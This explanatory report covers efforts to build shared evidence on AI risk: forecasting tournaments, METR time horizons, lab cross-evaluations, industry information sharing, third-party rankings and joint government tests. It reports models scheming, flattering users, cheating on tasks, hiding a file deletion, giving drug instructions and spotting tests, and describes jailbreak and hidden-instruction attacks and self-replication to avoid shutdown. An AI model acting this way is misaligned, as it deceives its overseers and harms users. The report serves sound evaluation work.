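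Over April and May 2023, the participants read background material, wrote out their reasoning and argued with the other side. The median specialist spent 31 hours on this and the median superforecaster 80. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the concerned estimate went from 250 times the sceptical one to about 170 times.

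### What the cruxes explained

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, which are factual questions whose answers would change the mind of someone on one side of a dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted cruxes whose answers people could check by 2030. For each candidate, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe about catastrophe if it did or did not happen. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as informative, because someone who is already sure an event will happen learns nothing when it does.

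One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Opponents could also disagree about what counts, because renting ordinary servers and starting new copies there is much easier than breaking into a secured computing cluster.

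Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the rest of the gap arose because participants had not tried hard enough or had misunderstood one another. Different expectations about the years up to 2030 explained less of it than different expectations about the more distant future, including how soon AI would surpass people and how well society would respond, though the near-term differences explained little. The groups also seemed to have different general outlooks. Many sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that a prediction of extinction needs very strong evidence. The concerned participants thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

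The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median concerned participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) described this as one of the work's most thought-provoking conclusions. The result suggests many sceptics doubted the speed and severity of the danger more than its existence. But people who expect to have a thousand years to prepare will want very different policies from those who expect ten.

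FRI's study resembled joint fact-finding in that the opponents framed the questions together and the convener belonged to neither group. But the opponents commissioned no new tests, and no official had promised to act on the result. Rosenberg and colleagues later published the work in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

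### Why the same evidence can leave people far apart

Two people can accept the same evidence, reason correctly and still disagree about as much as before. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 0.1% probability that the danger is real (odds of 1 to 999) and a worried expert starts with 20% (1 to 4). Both then accept a finding that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten, which takes the sceptic to 10 to 999, or about 1%, and the expert to 10 to 4, or about 71%.

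| | Starting estimate | After alarming evidence (odds × 10) | After reassuring evidence (odds ÷ 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Worried expert | 20% | 71% | 2.4% |

The alarming evidence widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 70, and equally strong reassuring evidence narrows it to about 2.4. But in every column the expert's odds are about 250 times the sceptic's. Raising the sceptic to 20%, where the expert began, would take evidence about 250 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, and very few single findings about AI are that strong.

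In practice, the two people will probably also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Suppose an AI passes a hard test, and the expert thinks this was 90% likely in a dangerous world and 30% likely in a safe one. The expert's odds should triple, raising the estimate from 20% to 43%. The sceptic agrees about the dangerous world but thinks the result was 80% likely in a safe one, because they expect developers to build capable AI anyway and keep it under control. The sceptic's estimate then rises only from 0.1% to 0.11%.

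### Capabilities outran the forecasts

Participants in the 2022 tournament had also forecast AI progress over the next few years, and FRI later checked those forecasts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. The specialists came closer, but both groups had expected much slower progress. FRI found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their concern about the long term, so the early results could not show whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe was better.

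FRI's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys more than 300 experts repeatedly over three years so researchers can see whose predictions hold up. In results published in late 2025, the experts on average gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, 28% to one of slow progress, and the rest to a middle course. The question had no "none of these" option, so the figures are hard to interpret if some experts expected fast progress in some fields and slow progress in others.

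The median expert on the panel also gave about a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar reward. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI solved one in autumn 2026, in 88 hours. A 60% forecast is consistent with that result, but few of the experts can have expected it to take only a year.

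Some people changed their minds as a result. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier, even cautious colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the great open problems of mathematics. Aaronson wrote that "the wild prophecies have come true" and complained of people who name a new threshold each time AI crosses the last one. If people write down their cruxes in advance, everyone can see what each person said would change their mind. This makes it harder to move the threshold, though it can't force anyone to follow through.

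### METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of this progress is the time horizon, which METR researchers defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The researchers fitted a curve to this pattern for each model, and defined its time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours, and it will fail at some much shorter tasks.

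In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By the start of 2026 it was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who had since joined METR, had predicted in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she called her prediction much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

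METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase per year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. These tasks are harder than the old ones, so the 27-hour figure can't be used to score Cotra's prediction.

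Outsiders have checked the statistics. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including the attempts that people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, but only METR has the data to test this. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

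It is harder to tell how well the time horizon predicts performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from models' benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI reported that in October its agents finished about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help. By that measure, the agents' 50% horizon would be a few hours, not a day.

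The two sets of numbers can both be right. METR's checkable tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the answer, while a task inside a company may depend on a conversation from last month or a goal that nobody has written down. METR's own results are consistent with this explanation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that researchers at Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from their own jobs, and none met the standard they expect of an employee.

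### The common-ground statement of 2025

Two widely read works published in April 2025 came to represent the two sides of the argument. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a future in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting like a separate species.

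In November 2025 Kokotajlo and two co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor in the magazine *Asterisk*. Several points turned on what they called strong AGI, roughly an AI that matches or exceeds people at essentially all intellectual work. They agreed, among other things, that:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, but strong AGI would not be one if it arrived soon
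- AI will probably reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon, yet may still fail at mundane tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet
- nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend, so AI should not control critical systems
- companies should be open to audits, and governments should be able to detect a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research.

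This is a small-scale shared factual assessment, mixed with some policy. The authors could agree on the first point because they described what would follow if strong AGI arrived soon, without settling whether it would. Both sides also agreed that audits were needed, one to catch a catastrophe early and the other to replace speculation with evidence. But all five were independent writers who didn't answer to any frontier developer, and the statement wasn't binding on anyone.

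### Agreement on what models can do, disagreement on what follows

By November 2026 the main disputants largely agreed that AI models were improving very quickly on well-specified tasks with checkable answers and remained weaker on open-ended work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), called AI transformative and expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had come to expect superintelligence by 2030, conceded in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that current models are "worse than humans at almost everything". The two sides still disagreed about at least four things that measurements of AI capabilities do not settle.

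The first is whether success on checkable tasks will carry over to AI research. Patel thinks it will, because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels. Developers need a change that makes a model learn faster, not a beautiful theory, and they can measure that by how well the model predicts text it has never seen. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Another critic told Patel that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't game. Patel replied that general improvements in AI show up on many measures at once.

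Even if AI can do AI research, it may not cause an explosion in capabilities. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo mainly debated whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that it could. He gave about a 20% chance of an explosion that would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% because he expected AI's present weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly once AI did the research. Patel is closer to Kokotajlo's view and cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research, including METR's assessment from inside Anthropic.

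In odds, 20% and 50% differ by a factor of four, far less than the factor of about 200 between the groups at the end of FRI's study. But these are different people answering a question about capability rather than catastrophe, so the smaller factor does not show that the old gap has closed. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference was not huge and that society needs a serious plan on either estimate.

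The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI capabilities will change the world. Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Kapoor and colleagues say that people and organisations adapt slowly, and that this will determine the speed of change more than the technology will. AI may find a new drug in a week, but clinical trials still take years. They want faster trials and a more resilient society, and they object to the assumption that superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles. History supports their view, since factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. The other side replies that AI, unlike electric motors, could do the reorganising itself.

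The last disagreement is about how very capable AI would treat people. Kokotajlo believes that unless companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to AI with goals of its own. Erdil does not expect AI to kill everyone in the next few years. They argued over how reassuring it is that current models mostly seem nice.

Joint research could help most with the first question. The two sides could choose a set of open-ended research problems and agree beforehand on who will judge the results and what counts as success. It is much harder to study how AI will behave once it is far more capable than its overseers, because people can still switch off every model available for testing.

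## AI companies testing each other's models and sharing threat information

In June and early July 2025, the rival frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of this kind between AI laboratories.

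OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API, which paying customers use to build on a model. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model because they would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe the models more than the products people used. Apart from the relaxed safeguards, an ordinary customer could have run much the same tests.

### What each company found

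Anthropic tested the models in simulated situations, often long ones, to see whether they would help people do harm, flatter users, report wrongdoing or try to preserve themselves. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, says no model was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models to cooperate with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them when they were wrong.

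OpenAI's tests covered four areas.

| Area | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting instructions | Keep a password secret, or follow the operator's rules when a user pushes against them | Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on the password; Claude was slightly ahead of o3 on conflicting rules |
| Jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above Claude; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
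| Invented answers | Questions about people and obscure facts, without web search | Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and invented more |
| Scheming | 13 simulated jobs in which cheating or lying pays, 100 runs each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; the two companies' models hardly differed overall |

Both companies published results that favoured their rival, which makes the reports more credible. They also reached similar conclusions about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by different methods. But OpenAI repeatedly said that GPT-5, which it had launched earlier that August, had improved on the weaknesses Anthropic found. GPT-5 was not part of the exchange, so the evidence for those improvements came from OpenAI's own tests.

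### How the settings affected the scores

OpenAI's report shows how much some of these scores depended on choices that aren't visible in the headline results. On one set of factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, but they differed in how often they answered. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 questions out of 100, a bold one answers all 100, and each gets half its answers right. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one has no penalty, the bold model wins by 50 to 15. If a wrong answer loses a point, both score zero. If it loses two points, the cautious model wins by −15 to −50. Which rule is reasonable depends on what the model will be used for. OpenAI added that these questions are almost trivial for current models with web search.

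OpenAI used an automated grader for the jailbreak test. Its staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that most of Claude's deficit came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord asked how to keep out babies, old people and disabled people without saying so. The grader counted Sonnet 4's outright refusal as a success but Opus 4's advice to judge every applicant by the same lawful criteria as a failure.

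Another test asked each model to act as a maths tutor who never gives away the answer. Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with reasoning. OpenAI's models can take such rules in a separate "developer message". With one, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left the developer message out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent. This made the comparison fair but understated the results OpenAI's customers could get.

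The tests probably favoured Claude, because OpenAI's testers had found many of the hostile prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models. They then replayed those prompts against Claude, which may have had different weaknesses that nobody was looking for. Most of the scheming tests originated in a similar way. The average scheming rates could also mislead, because a 5% average across 13 jobs can mean that a model cheats in 5% of runs of every job, or in 65% of runs of one job and never in the others. OpenAI therefore also reported how many jobs fell below certain rates. In some runs, models from both companies concluded that they were being tested, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

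OpenAI warned against sweeping claims, partly because each company knew its own models better than the other's. It said the tests examined what models might attempt under stress, not how likely harm was in practice. Anthropic likewise said its scenarios did not represent ordinary use, according to VentureBeat.

### Two reports without a common question

The exchange was only partly joint fact-finding. Each company let a competitor test its models and publish the results, which is more than most parties to a dispute allow. But each chose its own questions, used its own tests and wrote its own report. Critics and governments did not help design the exchange, and no decision depended on the outcome.

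The companies could have agreed on one question, such as how often each model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. They could have written the prompts together and had staff from both companies grade the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. Blind grading would have helped with the grader's errors, which affected Claude more. OpenAI found and disclosed those errors, but a less scrupulous rival could have left them in.

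The companies' separate tests covered a wider range of subjects than a single agreed test would have. Anthropic argued that there are too many possible scenarios for one research team to explore, and OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests covered specialised subjects, such as whistleblowing, that were outside OpenAI's usual priorities. The best design would probably combine a small set of shared tests with each company's own.

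Both companies have since replaced the models tested in the 2025 exchange, and by December 2026 OpenAI's newest were GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran its own simulations on 14 models from six developers, including itself, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese companies, to look for serious misbehaviour by AI agents (Anthropic, 2026). This comparison was broader than the 2025 exchange, but one of the competitors, Anthropic, chose all the scenarios.

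### The Frontier Model Forum

Developers also exchange information privately, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. Its executive director named the same six members in June testimony to a US House subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). The list does not include xAI or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

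In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways of corrupting a model's training data
- threats, including who is attacking the models and how
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

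By February 2026 the members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum said the sharing had helped members make their models safer, but the update includes no figures and no example of a model that a company had changed as a result. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

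The third category comes closest to a shared factual assessment. If one developer finds that its new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, its competitors can check their own models before release. But each company decides what to disclose, and the exchange is confidential, so critics can't use the evidence or find out what is missing from it. Antitrust law also restricts what the members can discuss, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance.

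In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This use of the forum also protected their revenue. The copying technique is called distillation. A company sends a powerful model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Distillation has legitimate uses, but the three companies were concerned about attempts that broke their terms of service. A copier can spread its questions across several companies' models, so one company's records may show only part of the pattern.

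Meserole argued that copying a model endangers the public because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards, and criminals can use it freely if its maker releases it openly. That is plausible, but copying also costs the original developers money. Their willingness to share evidence of others' misconduct therefore only weakly suggests that they would share embarrassing findings about their own models.

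The forum's clearest attempt at a common method is a scale, introduced in November 2026, for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, which security specialists use to rate software flaws. The rating combines scores for how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale, hoping that developers and governments could discuss severity in the same terms.

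In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Frontier Model Forum promises to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and invites public comments until 21 December 2026. This resembles the stage of joint fact-finding in which opponents agree on methods before they see the data. However, outsiders can only comment on a draft that the companies helped write, and how the four scores are combined will affect which jailbreaks a company has to fix first.

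### Rankings made without the developers' agreement

Anyone who can buy access to a released model can test it, and several organisations now publish rankings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, grades companies instead of models. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts reviews each company's policies and practices and assigns letter grades. The best overall grade in both 2025 editions was a C+. In the July edition, no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

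On 1 December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 17 benchmarks and includes reports on 78 models. One benchmark counts how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark consists of 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

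OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported. Google, a member of the Frontier Model Forum, also made one of the better models in the ranking, the newer Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0%.

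The score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the others would also score 0.8%. Replacing a few scenarios could easily reverse the order of two models that score 0.8% and 1.1%, but could not plausibly close the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the graders judged each run correctly. OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows that such errors can affect some companies more than others. As a security company, Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to find weaknesses. A trusted third party could inspect the questions and a random sample of the graded runs, much as auditors did with the confidential Six Cities records.

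### Why the rankings can disagree

On Gray Swan's benchmark for biological weapons, a single jailbreak attempt succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. By that measure Astra is about twice as safe, but a determined attacker would try many times. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 95% of the time against Astra and 99.8% of the time against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and the developer may close the account. Even so, a large difference between models on a single attempt can become small over many attempts.

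*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranked four leading models in July 2026 by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards reliably. This measure may be more useful to a government worried about terrorists with small budgets than the rate per attempt, which may matter more to a company worried about casual misuse.

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counts only harmful answers, even though nobody would want to use it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that also gives credit for answering harmless requests. On this index, an overcautious model can score lower than one that occasionally gives a harmful answer. No test can determine how many harmless requests a model should refuse to prevent one harmful answer, so people who agree on every measurement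 can still rank the models differently.

Developers have tended to respond to poor results by pointing to something the testers did not measure. OpenAI accepted most of Anthropic's criticisms in 2025 and said that GPT-5 was better. Google DeepMind responded that the July 2025 AI Safety Index did not reflect all of the company's safety work. Both replies may have been true. Outsiders can check OpenAI's claim by running the same tests on GPT-5, but they can check Google DeepMind's only if the company shows them the work.

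## Joint government tests and the International AI Safety Report

Governments don't sell AI models, and they can ask developers for access that no customer can buy. Since late 2024, they have tried to produce a shared factual assessment in two ways. Nine countries and the European Union belong to an international network whose institutes test models together. A larger group backs the International AI Safety Report, in which independent scientists summarise the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it could cause harm.

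### The American and British test of o1

The US and UK AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, examined OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, published the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

The institutes ran separate tests, and their results on hacking conflicted. The US institute tested o1 on 40 public challenges. It solved 45% of them and the best older model solved 35%, a difference of four tasks. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. On those at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36% and the best older model 46%. A government with only one of these results could have concluded that o1 was better at hacking than older models, or that it was worse. The institutes concluded that o1 was largely comparable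 to the older models, with some extra skill in cryptography.

The testers had little time, and o1 had trouble using software tools, so they adjusted their set-up to help it recover from errors. OpenAI saw the findings before it released o1, and the public saw them 13 days after the release, without the British results on biology.

Both governments later renamed their institutes, the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British one to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). CAISI tests unreleased models under its own agreements with developers. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements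 with both institutes. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and some of the testing can be classified. This lets officials learn more, but outside critics can't use classified results as common ground.

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes this to a Politico report based on unnamed sources. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly wrote. If the account is right, British testers may now see a model only after its release, when a conflicting result like the one on o1 could no longer affect the decision to release it.

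### Three joint exercises

The US institute founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network has run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test models rather than to judge particular ones.

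| Published | Led by | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | One model on school maths, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Two models' safeguards in ten languages, and one model's hacking skills |
| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | AI agents: leaks of private data and fraud in nine languages, and hacking |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same maths questions to Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. Singapore scored it at 89.9% and the United States at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the teams compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the difference to how their software read the answers and limited their length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

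The reading comprehension scores differed even though no one made a mistake. The American testers gave the model detailed instructions, told it to reason step by step, and got 82.7 out of 100. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. The American score is closer to the model's best performance, while the other two are closer to what a casual user might see. A developer and a critic could each honestly quote a different score and accuse the other of bias.

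The second exercise tested how well safeguards hold up across languages. AI models used as graders gave fairly similar results in most languages. But the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that people fluent in the languages found grading errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also disagreed with each other about what counted as a safe answer, even within one language.

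The third exercise was the largest. The network published its results at a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists every member except the United States as a participant. In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the tasks on fraud and private data. In its best language, the larger of the two models reached about 57% and the smaller about 35%. The highest rates in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations were about 99%.

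These pass rates measure whether an agent completed its task as well as whether it acted safely. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules. In some tasks, a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The agent failed if it obeyed that instruction or if it refused the harmless task it had been given. In tasks with vague instructions, an agent failed if it could not use the tools, so a model that was bad at using tools could score as low as one that acted unsafely.

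People and two AI judges graded the runs. The judges disagreed with the people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. If people passed 40% of an agent's runs and an AI judge disagreed on 23% of the runs, always in the agent's favour, the judge's pass rate would be 63%.

In the hacking tests, doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Making the answers more random worsened one model's performance and hardly affected the other's. The agents also ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the testers may have underestimated the agents' abilities.

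### What the network agrees on

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and took "safety" out of the network's name, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In February 2026 they published eight areas of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists. Evaluators should:

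- decide what they are testing for before they start
- publish their methods, so that others can repeat the work
- match the set-up to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use
- check the results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- explain the main findings in plain language
- estimate uncertainty and make the tests realistic
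- consider different languages and cultures.

They left five questions open: whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to prioritize when money and time are short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it.

This agreement is about method, and much of it is ordinary scientific practice, but it would have prevented the confusion over Singapore's maths score. In July 2026 the members added detailed guidance in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly of capability. It leaves out AI agents, attacks on safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm. It also leaves out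 the interpretation of results, which is what developers and their critics mostly argue about.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three members have since published their own answers to some of the open questions. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for details that could help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. It calls this exception "selective disclosure", which does not include hiding unfavourable results. France's institute advises evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

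The members also have different reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI wants the network's practices to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" and will keep advocating for US interests there. Parties to joint fact-finding may have interests, but this network has no neutral convener to balance them because its coordinator is also a member.

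### How scientists write the International AI Safety Report

Countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 asked for a report on the state of the science. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) says the interim version involved 30 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the EU and the UN. The 2025 edition was backed by 30 governments and three international organisations, though later accounts often credit it to 33 governments.

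A team of independent researchers writes the text under Bengio's direction. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. AI companies and civil-society groups comment too, but the writers have the final say on the content. They make no policy recommendations, for much the same reason that the Health Effects Institute makes none.

Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement instead of settling it by vote. For example, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) draws on the 2025 edition to show that experts differ on how likely or how near a loss of human control over AI is, and that some believe it could end in "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The report gives governments the range of opinion but no single estimate.

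The 2026 edition found that AI had kept improving quickly, particularly in mathematics, coding and work without supervision, though its abilities remained uneven. Several developers had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes pre-release testing less reliable. The report described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt measures that prove useless or harmful if they act early, and may be too late if they wait for proof.

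China, the UK and the EU backed the 2026 edition, but Time reported that the United States did not, although it had supported the previous one. American researchers still helped to write the 2026 report. It is less of a shared assessment without the backing of the government that oversees most of the leading developers, though its findings are no less accurate.

An annual report also has trouble keeping up with AI progress. OpenAI announced striking results for its o3 model after the 2025 edition's writers had finished, and Bengio had to add a note about them. The team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. METR's time horizons would grow about tenfold between editions at their recent pace.

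### Expert synthesis compared with joint fact-finding

The report is the broadest shared assessment of AI risk so far. Unlike the parties to a joint study, developers and their critics do not choose its questions or its authors, though they can comment on drafts. The writers commission no tests. They summarise published work, which for unreleased models is mostly what developers have chosen to disclose. The finding about biological weapons, for example, depends on the companies' own accounts of their tests, so selective disclosure could distort even a careful summary.

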